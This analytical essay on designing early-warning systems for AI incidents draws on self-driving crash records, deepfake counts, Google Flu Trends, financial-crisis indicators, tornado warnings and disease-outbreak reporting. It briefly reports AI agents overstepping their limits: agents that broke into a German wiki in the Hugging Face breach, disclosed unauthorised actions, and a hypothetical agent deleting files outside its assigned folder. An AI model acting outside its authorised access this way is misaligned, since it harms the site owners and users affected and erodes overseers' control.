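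Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the first phase, but the state series could never be in that phase because it had at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the two series agreed 13 times, and this rate of one third is still poor, though better than the roughly one fifth expected by chance. The AIID series also included Teslas under human supervision and a few cases from outside California, so the two sources were not recording quite the same thing.

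The clearest failure involves Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In the state's record, Cruise's collisions then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Incidents recorded in AIID rose because the suspension was big news. Anyone relying on AIID would have concluded that the danger was growing when the cars were no longer operating.

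In the abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Abraham and colleagues argue that having human experts read the same database "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss". They set aside the Tesla cases, read the remaining reports and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that marked the company's deployment there, and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

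The software found breaks in the database in February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024, none of them near Cruise's exit. In the state's record, it found breaks in December 2021 and August 2023, which seem to be the two that the researchers believe their reading recovered. If so, the dates from that reading were six months and two months late, which is reasonable for a historical account but less impressive for a warning.

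The broader claim that expert judgement can bridge the gap needs a better test. The researchers did the reading themselves instead of convening a panel, and they already knew the field's history, including what had happened to Cruise. Although they deliberately ignored companies' safety reports, they could not exclude this knowledge from their judgements.

They also assumed that developers avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that incidents depend mainly on the miles driven. On that assumption, a reader can detect a change in exposure but never a change in the true rate. The paper concedes that the reading identified changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk. Knowing that a company has put many more cars on the road is useful, but it doesn't answer the question the phases are supposed to answer.

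A fairer test would use experts who had not seen the official record. Each would read the database's reports up to a given month and write down a phase before seeing later ones. The researchers could then measure how well the experts agreed with each other and with the official record. Abraham and colleagues suggest studying driver-assistance systems next, which have more incidents. US manufacturers must report many crashes involving these systems to the federal government. But as Lin and colleagues note, the federal data lack a measure of exposure, so the test would also need mileage from the manufacturers.

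### Deepfakes: no official record

No authority counts deepfakes, so the study could only test whether its method gives a stable answer for them. It used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. After the adjustments, the software found a break in March 2022. The excess was below its long-run average before then and averaged 0.43 standard deviations above it over the next 43 months.

Raw counts stayed near zero until 2023, so the adjusted signal seems to have moved almost a year earlier. That lead would be very valuable to a warning system. However, the researchers found the break by fitting a trend to the whole series, which ran to 2025. The study doesn't show that the method would have detected the break in the spring of 2022, without the later data.

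The measure of exposure is also weak. Abraham and colleagues added up the "stars" that users of GitHub, a site for sharing software, had given to eight deepfake and voice-cloning projects, and halved the weight of old stars every two years. A star is roughly a bookmark, so it does not show whether the person ever made a deepfake, and the count leaves out people who use commercial apps. They accept that their results therefore describe reporting relative to the availability of tools rather than true risk.

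They ran many robustness checks, varying how quickly the weight given to old stars declined, how much random variation the model allowed, how readily the software detected a break, and the threshold between low and high risk. A low period was still followed by a high one over wide ranges of these settings.

The date was much less stable. Changing the weighting of old stars moved the main break to February 2022, and one rerun put it in September 2021. Searching for smaller breaks put the start of the high period in January 2023. These dates span 16 months, and at the latest date, the adjusted signal gives no lead over the raw counts.

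The proposed cause doesn't fit either. The paper links the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Roop's repository to 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion to 17 August 2023. Both appeared more than a year after the break, and their timing fits the 2023 surge in raw counts much better.

The risk estimate for the end of the series depends heavily on the denominator. Between February and September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. But the exposure measure had grown so much that the adjusted signal was close to its long-run average, and the version of the analysis with smaller breaks labels these months "rare mitigated". Deepfake tools may have become less harmful per user, or GitHub stars may have grown faster than the use of deepfakes. The study leaves open which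 explanation is right, and its data can't distinguish between them.

Its policy conclusions need similar caution. The researchers attribute a significant fall in risk to a TikTok rule change in August 2020, comparing the three months before it with the three months after. There were only about 0.3 recorded deepfake incidents a month around that time, which implies about two over the six months.

### How a good fit can go bad

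Google Flu Trends shows what can happen when analysts rely on an unofficial signal for years. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate flu levels from people's searches. From the 50 million most common searches, Google chose the 45 that best matched the share of US doctor visits for flu-like illness between 2003 and 2007. The estimates were ready about a day after each week ended, while the official figures took one to two weeks.

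*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared how well the model matched the past with how well it worked live. Across the United States, the model explained 91% of the weekly variation in the years used to build it and 64% afterwards. For New York, the figure fell from 89% to 3%.

The worst miss came in the spring of 2009, when the first flu pandemic in over forty years began. The live model picked up about 3% of the excess illness that doctors were seeing nationally. Google rebuilt it that autumn using data from the missed wave. The new version reproduced 94% of that wave, but this was again in hindsight. In the winter of 2012/13, it estimated the peak at 10.6% of doctor visits, when the official figure was 6.1%.

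Olson and colleagues suggest that people had changed how they searched, and that later epidemics differed from earlier ones in timing, geography and the ages of those who fell ill. A model can't learn about a kind of epidemic that is missing from its data. Choosing 45 terms from 50 million also makes it likely that some will match by chance, and there is no reason to expect those matches to last.

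*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) partly defends the service. Official flu figures are themselves incomplete when first released, so Google's estimates should be compared with what officials knew at the time. Google's average squared error was still about 2.5 times that of the first official figures, even excluding the 2012/13 season, when its estimates were especially poor. But correcting Google's estimates with the previous three weeks of data cut their error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012/13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the first official figures. Google had closed the service in 2015, before the paper was published.

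The remedy worked because doctors kept reporting, so new official data showed every week how far the search-based estimate had drifted. A record that could serve the same purpose exists for self-driving cars in California, but not for deepfakes, chatbot conversations or most uses of AI agents. If GitHub stars stopped tracking the use of deepfake tools, nobody would have a reliable figure to check them against. An unofficial signal is therefore most useful as a supplement to a slower, better source, even if that source covers only a sample of cases.

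### The minimum data for a rate

A global system would need four kinds of data before it could calculate rates for AI incidents:

- **Usage by model and task.** This is the denominator. It needs a common unit, because one company might count each message as a session and another a whole day's work by an agent. The breakdown by task matters because a chatbot that suggests recipes has fewer chances to do damage than an agent that can delete files.
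- **Version.** Suppose a model causes 2 incidents per million sessions, and an update that causes 8 takes over a tenth of its use. The overall rate rises only to 2.6. An analyst who can separate the versions will see that the update is four times as dangerous.
- **Date of the event.** Without it, a batch of old incidents that a developer discovers in October looks like an October crisis.
- **Date of the report.** The gap between the two dates gives the reporting delay, which nowcasting requires.

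These would give a rate of reported incidents, but not the reporting probability. To estimate that, auditors have to look for incidents independently, for example by checking a random sample of sessions. If they found 40 incidents and only two had already been reported, the reporting probability would be about 5%, though with so few cases anything from about 1% to 17% would be plausible. Auditors would also need to repeat the exercise, since the probability can change as quickly as news coverage does.

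Usage figures are the hardest of the four to get. Companies publish impressive totals, such as weekly users, but have reason to withhold breakdowns by model and task, because these would show competitors and investors which products are growing or failing. Outsiders could also use them to calculate a failure rate for each product, which could help rivals' sales teams and anyone suing the company. Incident reports carry some of the same legal risk.

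An outsider can tell whether a product's incident rate is changing without knowing its total use, as long as the company discloses how fast that use is growing. A company could set its use in January 2027 at 100 and report 150 a year later without revealing how many sessions either number represents. If recorded incidents doubled over that year and the reporting probability stayed the same, the rate would have risen by a third. Comparing two companies requires the actual totals, but a regulator could receive those in confidence and publish only the rates.

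## When to raise an alarm

Even when an estimate of risk is reliable, someone has to choose an alarm threshold, the value of an indicator at which a warning goes out. With the same data, raising the threshold reduces false alarms, which are warnings not followed by a harmful event, but causes the system to miss more events. Better data can reduce both kinds of error.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

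Suppose that one month in a hundred precedes a serious event. A detector raises an alarm in 90% of those months and in 5% of ordinary months, which sounds like good performance. Here are its results over 10,000 months, for example from watching 100 AI products for a little over eight years:

| | Event follows | No event follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

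Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. Ordinary months are 99 times as common as dangerous ones, so false alarms in just 5% of them far outnumber the events that the detector catches. Alarms are still informative because they raise the probability of an event from 1% to about 15%, while silence lowers it to about 0.1%.

Whether 15% is enough depends on the cost of responding. Call that cost R, and let A be the harm that the response would prevent if an event really were coming. If p is the probability that one is coming, responding pays off on average when

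p × A > R

or in other words when p is greater than R/A. At 15%, the response has to prevent at least 6.5 times as much harm as it costs. Asking a developer for its logs would probably pass this test, but switching off a hospital's software might not.

The costs also affect which threshold is best. Suppose a stricter setting of the same detector catches only 60% of dangerous months but gives false alarms in just 1% of ordinary ones. Then 60 of its 159 alarms, or 38%, are correct. The next table shows the net benefit of responding to every alarm over the 10,000 months, in multiples of the cost of one response.

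| Harm prevented per correct alarm | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the cost of a response | −135 | 141 |
| 10 times | 315 | 441 |
| 50 times | 3,915 | 2,841 |

The loose setting catches 30 more events but raises 426 more alarms, so it is better only if preventing one event is worth more than about 14 responses to alarms. Someone who looked only at the share of alarms that were correct would always choose the strict setting, even if missing an event would be ruinous.

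### The signals approach

Economists have worked for decades on when to raise an alarm, and financial crises are the best-developed case. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed monitoring several economic indicators that tend to behave unusually before a crisis. An indicator that crosses its threshold signals that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months.

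Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, set out the method in detail. A crisis is a month in which a weighted average of the currency's fall and the country's loss of foreign reserves exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations. There are 15 candidate indicators, such as export growth and the gap between the real exchange rate and its trend. For each indicator, the analyst sorts past months into four cells:

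| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The quality of the indicator is its noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio divides the share of quiet months with a false signal by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct one. Lower is better, and an indicator that signalled at random would score about 1. When Berg and Pattillo recalculated the ratios for 23 countries, the real exchange rate scored 0.25. Stock prices scored 1.59, so they signalled in a larger share of quiet months than of pre-crisis months.

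The analyst sets the threshold by trying a range of percentiles and keeping the one with the lowest ratio. Each percentile is calculated from the country's own history. For example, credit growth might count as a signal whenever it is in the top 20% of that country's months. Every country has the same percentile threshold, but the corresponding growth rate varies by country.

The ratio doesn't account for how rare crises are. The detector in the earlier example has a ratio of 0.05/0.90, or 0.056, which is far better than the real exchange rate's, but 85% of its alarms are false. Borio and Drehmann (2009) overlooked this in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*. They tested indicators with ratios of 6% to 14% and took this to mean that between one and three signals in 20 would be wrong. Their best indicator caught 10 of 13 crises, with false signals in 4% of quiet years. But their data covered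 18 countries over 24 years, so there were very roughly 350 quiet years and about 14 false signals. Even if all 10 crises had correct signals in each of the three years before them, about a third of all signals would be false.

Choosing the lowest ratio also tends to produce very strict thresholds. For two of the three indicators Borio and Drehmann examined, the resulting thresholds caught only 8% and 15% of crises. They preferred to choose the lowest ratio among thresholds that caught at least two-thirds of crises. They thought weighting the two errors by their costs would be ideal, but that those costs are hard to measure.

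Weights that look neutral can also mislead. *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) follows a common practice of giving equal weight to the share of crises missed and the share of quiet periods with a false alarm. In the 10,000-month example, this would treat one missed event as being as bad as 99 false alarms, because there are 99 times as many ordinary months as events. That may be a sensible preference, but policymakers should choose it deliberately.

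### The credit-to-GDP gap

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has applied the signals approach to banking crises. Its best-known indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to GDP and its long-term trend. A large gap suggests a lending boom that may end in a crisis. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018) puts the best threshold at 9 percentage points. The UK's gap passed 9 before its crises of 1991 and 2007, but also at times when no crisis followed. A threshold above 11.5 would have missed the 2007 crisis.

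Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, uses the gap as a guide to how much extra capital regulators should demand during a boom. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, explain that the guide sets this buffer at zero when the gap is below 2 points and caps it at 2.5% when the gap is above 10. In between, it rises in a straight line:

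buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

At a gap of 6 points, the buffer is 1.25% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, so a bank with €100 billion in risk-weighted assets would need an extra €1.25 billion of capital. Regulators don't have to follow the formula. The Bank of England, for example, looks at 18 core indicators. The sliding scale is probably the most useful part of this for AI, because regulators can start with a small precaution before they are sure a crisis is coming.

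If a boom lasts long enough, though, the trend catches up with it and the gap between them shrinks. The Dutch gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008. The smooth trend in Abraham and colleagues' deepfake model has the same weakness.

### How the models did on new crises

A good fit to past data is a poor guide to live performance, as Google Flu Trends showed. Berg and Pattillo fitted the signals model to data up to April 1995, then applied it to the period through December 1997, which includes the Asian financial crisis. They combined the indicators into an estimated probability of crisis and counted an alarm when that probability passed 25%. The model caught 31 of 122 pre-crisis months (25%), and 52 of its 83 alarms (63%) were false. With a cut-off of 50%, five of its six alarms were right, but it caught only 4% of pre-crisis months.

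Alarms at the lower cut-off were still better than guessing, since a crisis followed 37% of them, compared with 24% of months without an alarm. But more than a quarter of the months in the test preceded a crisis. If only one in a hundred had, a crisis would have followed less than 2% of the alarms from a detector with the same error rates.

Borio and Drehmann ran a similar test for the global financial crisis, with thresholds chosen on data from 1980 to 2003. Their original indicator, which combined credit with share prices, gave no warning. A version that also included property prices did better, though its results depended heavily on the threshold.

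| Thresholds | Crises caught, 1980–2003 | Quiet years with a false alarm, 1980–2003 | Crises caught, 2004–08 | Quiet years with a false alarm, 2004–08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 77% | 13% | 50–57% | 33–35% |
| Strictest | 69% | 4% | 7–14% | 4–7% |

The ranges for 2004–08 reflect two definitions of a crisis. The strictest thresholds caught only the crisis in the United States. Some alarms counted as false because the crises they warned of came more than three years later. The researchers published the test in March 2009, when it was widely known that property was at the centre of the crisis. Their use of property prices was not pure hindsight, because earlier work had already recommended them and lacked only the data.

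Even the loosest thresholds missed Germany and the Netherlands, whose banks had lost money on investments abroad. A country that monitored only its own AI developers would similarly miss risks from models it imports.

Other studies of the 2008 crisis disagree about how predictable it was. *Macro-financial vulnerabilities and future financial stress* describes a model that would have issued a warning for the United States in the second quarter of 2006, more than a year before money markets seized up. But Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tested over sixty possible causes and found no link between most of the commonly cited ones and which countries the crisis hit.

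Machine learning has not solved the problem of when to raise an alarm. Beutel and colleagues compared machine-learning methods with logit, a simple and long-established statistical model, on 22 financial crises in 15 countries. The machine-learning methods fitted past crises almost perfectly but did worse than logit on later data, and often worse than a naive rule. With so few crises to learn from, a flexible method can easily pick up coincidences that don't recur. Logit would have flagged the 2007–08 crisis in advance for many countries.

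Models that predict currency crises have had mixed results in live use. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reviews several that International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff had tracked since 1999. One long-horizon model beat guesswork and private analysts' risk scores, the evidence on another was unclear, and two short-horizon models from the private sector generally did poorly. Edison (2000), writing at the US Federal Reserve, had already concluded in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* that such a model was useful for diagnosis but could not replace ordinary surveillance of a country. It seems right to treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely.

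### No catastrophes to learn from

One objection to copying these methods for AI is that there is no past AI catastrophe to fit a model to. Borio and Drehmann had only 13 crises, so catching one more would have raised their success rate by almost 8 percentage points. The 2018 BIS study had 30 and still urged caution. With no catastrophes, cells A and C of the table are empty, and nobody can calculate the noise-to-signal ratio. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that validating a risk model requires the outcomes the model is meant to prevent.

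Fraud, deepfakes and deleted files are common enough for analysts to test thresholds on real cases, so the objection doesn't apply to them. For catastrophes, there are three possible replies.

Near misses could stand in for the missing outcomes, so that a detector could at least be tested on whether it predicts them. But Jackson and colleagues say that near misses and other precursors are poorly documented. Even a perfect record would not show how often near misses lead to catastrophe. Suppose there were 30 similar near misses, roughly the number of unauthorised actions that developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and none became a catastrophe. The true share that would become one could be anywhere from zero to about 10%. Near misses are most useful for agents that exceed their instructions, where a blocked action and a successful one can have the same cause. They are much less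 useful for engineered pandemics, because many steps separate a refused question about a virus from an outbreak.

A panel of experts could also combine many weak indicators, which can provide strong evidence if the indicators are independent. Suppose each of five indicators is three times as likely to light up before an event as at other times, and the event has a starting probability of 1%. If all five light up, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 243 to 99, a probability of about 71%. If the five carry the same information in different forms, the probability is only about 3%. AI indicators are likely to overlap considerably. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI model's capabilities to be highly correlated, but note that most current risk models assume independence.

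Experts reportedly struggle to make informed judgements without prior data, and few people know both AI and the field under threat. Language models could imitate the missing experts cheaply, but then AI would be used to estimate the danger of AI. Expert panels are still worth having, particularly if members write down their probabilities separately and someone scores them on events that happen often enough to check. A bad record on data breaches, for example, would be a reason to ignore a panel, though a good record would not prove that it could foresee a catastrophe.

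The third possibility is to start from the cost of the response and work out how much evidence it needs. Suppose an AI failure would cause $1 billion of damage, the figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. With invented costs, the rule p > R/A gives:

| Response | Cost | Chance that it prevents the damage | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer for logs | $100,000 | 5% | 0.2% |
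| Send independent inspectors | $2 million | 20% | 1% |
| Suspend the model for a month | $400 million | 80% | 50% |

This is the best of the three replies, because a cheap response can be justified without a precise probability. Experts whose estimates of the danger range from 1% to 20% can still agree to send inspectors.

The rule is hard to apply to the largest harms. For damage of $1 trillion, the probability needed to suspend the model falls from 50% to 0.05%. Nobody can reliably tell 0.05% from 0.005%, so the decision would rest on a guess, and anyone willing to assume a large enough catastrophe could justify a permanent alarm. Jackson and colleagues add that risk models tend to underestimate the total danger because they cover only some scenarios, whereas setting a safety threshold requires a cautious upper estimate. For now, it is much easier to use the rule to justify investigating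 a possible catastrophe than to decide whether to suspend a model.

### When a warning works

A successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. The detector described earlier raised 585 alarms, of which 90 were correct. If people respond to every alarm and prevent two-thirds of those 90 events, only 30 alarms are followed by an event. The share of alarms that appear correct falls from 15% to 5%, although the detector has not changed. The 10 events it misses still happen, so it seems to catch 75% of events (30 of 40) when it really catches 90% (90 of 100).

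The economists Berg and Pattillo warned that a successful early-warning system might stop working once published, because governments and lenders would react to it. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis made the same point about the credit gap and argued that a weaker link between the gap and crises would be a sign of success. That could be true, but the same argument could be used to excuse a bad indicator. The 2018 BIS study showed two red signals for Canada, which had tightened its mortgage rules that January. Canada had no banking crisis in the next three years, but that alone doesn't show whether the signals were wrong or the rules helped.

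A correct alarm can look false if the response prevents the harm, so records should include what responders found as well as whether harm followed. If inspectors find the fault that the alarm described, the alarm was right, even if the developer fixed the fault before it caused harm. If they search properly and find nothing, the alarm was probably wrong. Publishing a warning can also cause the event it predicts, for example by prompting investors to pull their money out of a country. This is one argument for the IMF delivering its warnings confidentially.

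### Do people stop listening?

Tornado warnings are a good test of the usual argument against false alarms, which is that people learn to ignore warnings. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), in which Lim, Liu and Egnoto analysed four surveys of 4,162 people in the country's southeast. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. People thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were more common were, surprisingly, more likely to shelter.

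*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* reached a different conclusion by comparing casualties from 1986 onward in parts of the United States with different shares of false alarms. It found strong statistical evidence that deaths and injuries increase significantly when a higher share of recent local warnings were false alarms, according to a quotation in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

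Deaths and injuries are better evidence than survey answers, though places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that matter. It would be rash to assume that trust is unlimited or that it collapses after a few mistakes. An AI warning system may have less room for error than a tornado siren. Many of its alarms would go to companies that lose money each time they respond and keep a record of which alarms were wrong, whereas a family that spends twenty minutes in the basement loses little.

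### One alarm or several levels

Graded alarm levels let a system act on weak evidence without reducing trust in its most serious warning. The BIS marks a country amber when an indicator passes a threshold that would have caught at least 90% of past crises, and red when it passes a higher threshold that would have caught two-thirds. For AI, an amber alarm could trigger a request for logs, and a red one could trigger an inspection or suspension. The six incident phases that Abraham and colleagues proposed could help in choosing the level, but they describe how a type of harm is developing, and the level should also reflect how bad the next event could be.

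The World Health Organization (WHO) has found it awkward to have only one level of alarm. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, its director-general takes advice from an expert committee and then either declares a public health emergency of international concern or does not. During the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the committee met three times without recommending a declaration. It recommended one at its fourth meeting, in July 2019, when more than 1,600 people had died. The committee on the new coronavirus was divided over whether to recommend a declaration when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the director-general made one a week later. Members of that committee complained about the all-or-nothing choice and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

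WHO member states amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for the countries that had not rejected them. The amendments created a "pandemic emergency" for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. This level sits above the existing declaration, but the committee had wanted one below it. The reform would have helped the committee little in January 2020, when its members were divided over whether to raise any alarm at all. A warning system for AI risk should put its extra levels at the bottom of the scale, where the evidence is weakest and the responses are least burdensome.

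Alert levels can also fail. From 2002 to 2011 the United States used a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle colour. Because the warning was permanent, it gave people nothing to do in response. The government replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat and have an end date.

### What an alarm has to contain

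An alarm is useful only if the recipient can act on it without having to ask what it means. It should specify the hazard, the issuer's confidence, the recipient, the action and the date on which it expires. An invented alarm about a coding agent might contain:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Version 4.2 of the agent deletes files outside the folder that the user assigned |
| Confidence | 40% that the model itself is at fault, based on 14 reports, two of them confirmed from logs |
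| Recipient | The developer's security team and every company that hosts the agent |
| Action | Within 24 hours, switch off the agent's permission to delete files until the developer has tested a repair |
| Expiry | 14 days after issue, unless the issuer renews it |

An alarm's description of the hazard should include the affected version, or companies running a safe one will have to respond too. Its stated confidence should be the probability that this particular alarm is right, which is easy to confuse with the share of past events the detector caught. The 2018 BIS study explains that when a breach of the threshold has preceded 66% of crises, the chance of a crisis after a breach is not necessarily 66%. In its data that chance was around 50%, and for rarer events it could be far lower.

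An alarm has to go to someone who can carry out the action it calls for. A hosting company can withdraw a permission from an AI agent in minutes, but a ministry that receives the same alarm may first have to find out which companies use the agent. The action also needs to be specific, or recipients may not know what to do, as happened in the German floods of 2021.

Without an expiry date, an alarm tends to stay in force because nobody wants to be responsible for cancelling it. The WHO's temporary recommendations during an emergency lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them. For an alarm about an AI model that may change every few weeks, 14 days is more reasonable. Anyone who wants to renew the alarm then has to check whether the version that prompted it is still in use.

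## Why those who know of a failure may keep silent

No alarm can go out about a failure that nobody reports, and the people who learn of a failure first often lose by reporting it. Suppose that reporting costs a company 10, in any unit, and that exposure after concealment costs it 40. If q is the chance of exposure, silence costs 40q on average, so it is cheaper than reporting whenever

40q < 10

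or in other words when q is below 25%. The cut-off is the cost of reporting divided by the cost of exposure. Doubling the cost of exposure would lower it to 12.5%, and so would halving the cost of reporting.

Companies may keep silent about a failure because disclosing it can lead to investigations, delay products and help rivals. After the Hugging Face breach became public in July 2026, State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law and asked it to preserve its records. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 15 states made that demand, 42 attorneys general opened a broader investigation and House Democrats sent 23 questions. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI also briefly paused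 some of its training in August to add safety measures. Such a pause can delay a product. Rivals can also quote an incident report to customers or study it for clues about how a company trains its models.

Most of these harms to a company occur when a failure becomes known, whoever reveals it. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the breach five days before OpenAI claimed responsibility, so OpenAI's experience doesn't show how much volunteering an unknown failure would hurt a company. But a company deciding whether to volunteer one would still look at what happened to OpenAI.

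The benefits of a report go mostly to others. Rival developers can check their own agents for the same fault and website owners can look for damage, while the company that reports has already learned what it needed to know. Suppose a report costs the company 10 and prevents harm worth 100, of which only 2 would have fallen on the company. Its net cost of reporting is 8, and the cut-off falls only from 25% to 20%. If the chance of exposure is 15%, the company still does better by staying silent. Insurers have a similar problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they build a shared incident database, and describes parts of the infrastructure they need as public goods, which benefit people who did not help to pay for them.

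### The incentive not to look

A duty to report faults also penalises companies for finding them. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a serious fault. A search costs 1 and always finds the fault if it exists. Outsiders discover an unreported fault one time in ten. If they do, a company that didn't know about it pays only 15, because ignorance looks better than concealment. The table shows the average cost of each choice, using the original cost of exposure after concealment and then ten times that cost.

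| Choice | Exposure after concealment costs 40 | Exposure after concealment costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Search, and report any fault | 6 | 6 |
| Search, and conceal any fault | 3 | 21 |
| Don't search | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The higher penalty makes concealment the worst choice, but not searching is still by far the cheapest. These figures leave out some of the reasons companies have to search. A fault that deletes customers' files, for example, will lose the company sales whether or not anyone investigates it. The incentive not to look is therefore strongest when the fault harms people who are not the company's customers, as when an agent fills somebody else's website with messages.

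Companies can be as reluctant to count failures as to find them. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, asked OpenAI how many times in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits, and how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone. OpenAI replied three weeks later but did not answer these questions, according to Casar (2026). Anthropic did not answer a similar question either, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). The companies may have had no count, or may have withheld one. A company that keeps such a count creates a document that lawmakers and opposing lawyers can ask for.

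### Employees, customers, researchers and governments

An employee who reports a failure risks losing their job and their shares in the company, and perhaps being sued, but receives almost none of the benefit. Longterm Wiki summarises a US senator's letter of August 2024 about OpenAI non-disclosure agreements that allegedly could have stopped staff from taking safety concerns to regulators. Speaking anonymously to a journalist is safer, but it gives a warning system little information. A senator's letter, Blumenthal (2026), cites an OpenAI staffer who told Time magazine that incidents related to the Hugging Face breach had been happening internally for a while. The quotation doesn't include the number of incidents or their severity.

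Customers who suffer a failure may have their own reasons to keep quiet. To report the failure, a business whose AI agent deleted client records would have to admit that it gave the agent access to them, and it may still need the developer's help to recover the data. Hugging Face had more reason to speak, since it was the victim of an attack and had its own users to warn.

OpenAI has since said that it gives affected organisations the facts and lets them decide whether and when to go public. Mowshowitz's *What Also Happened* relays Mackenzie Arnold's objection that other reporting regimes, including those for cybersecurity, do not leave this choice to the victim and allow a delay of at most 90 days. If the victim decides, the company responsible could bribe or threaten it to stay silent.

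Outside researchers usually gain from publishing, unless they depend on a company for access. Redwood Research and METR had three people at OpenAI for a total of six days to study the Hugging Face attack, and took no payment. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, says that such groups want to stay on good terms with the company because it alone decides whether they get access. The worry is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that these investigators softened their findings, which were embarrassing for OpenAI. Researchers who work from public traces don't need permission, but they see much less.

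Governments receive reports of AI failures, but they can also have reasons to keep them quiet, because they host developers, buy their products and run websites that AI agents break into. A government that reveals a failure at a leading national company may deter investors. Health ministries have faced a similar choice for decades over whether to report disease outbreaks.

### What happens to countries that report outbreaks

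Reporting an outbreak can bring a country doctors and vaccines, but it can also bring bans on its exports and travellers. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) examined Peru's reporting of cholera in 1991 and India's reporting of plague in 1994, and argued that developing countries often gain little from reporting and suffer disproportionately for it.

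*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models the decision to report an outbreak as a signalling game, in which one player has information that the other must infer from the first player's actions. A government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and decides whether to report it. Other countries then decide whether to impose sanctions.

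They found that some sanctions encourage reporting. Silence becomes less attractive if other countries also restrict trade with a silent country because they suspect an undetected outbreak. In the earlier example, a silent country that lost 4 to suspicion whatever happened would lose 4 + 40q on average, so silence would be the better choice only when q was below 15%. Better detection technology may not lead to more reporting, because other countries take a report based on accurate tests more seriously and respond with harsher sanctions. Informal surveillance, such as news and rumours, is less likely to discourage disclosure because the government doesn't control it. An AI developer could face the same problem, since a carefully verified incident report does it the most damage.

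Some evidence suggests that countries respond to these incentives. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014), Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani studied African countries' reports of meningitis to the WHO between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak associated with the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and fewer countries reported meningitis. The fall was largest among countries that had previously reported relatively few cases. After a large epidemic in 1996, a new international scheme supplied vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, and reporting rose among countries that had not reported before. Both changes fit the theory, but vaccinating pilgrims may have prevented some cases, and more countries may have learned to recognise the disease after the 1996 epidemic.

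The International Health Regulations of 2005, which took effect in 2007, tried to change both the reasons to report and the reasons to keep silent. The old regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Under the new ones, a country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing any event that meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. Because of the last criterion, the prospect of a ban became a reason to report.

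The regulations also let the WHO act on unofficial information, which makes concealment riskier. SARS was then a recent example of that risk. In April 2003, China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing after a retired army surgeon told journalists that the city's hospitals held far more SARS patients than officials admitted. Suppose reporting a failure brings a loss of 10, and staying silent brings a loss of 40 if the failure is exposed. If outside detection raises the chance of exposure from 10% to 30%, the average loss from silence rises from 4 to 12, and reporting becomes the better choice.

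To limit the harm to countries that report, the regulations require other countries that impose extra restrictions to have scientific grounds and to explain to the WHO any significant interference with travel. But the WHO cannot fine a government or lift its restrictions.

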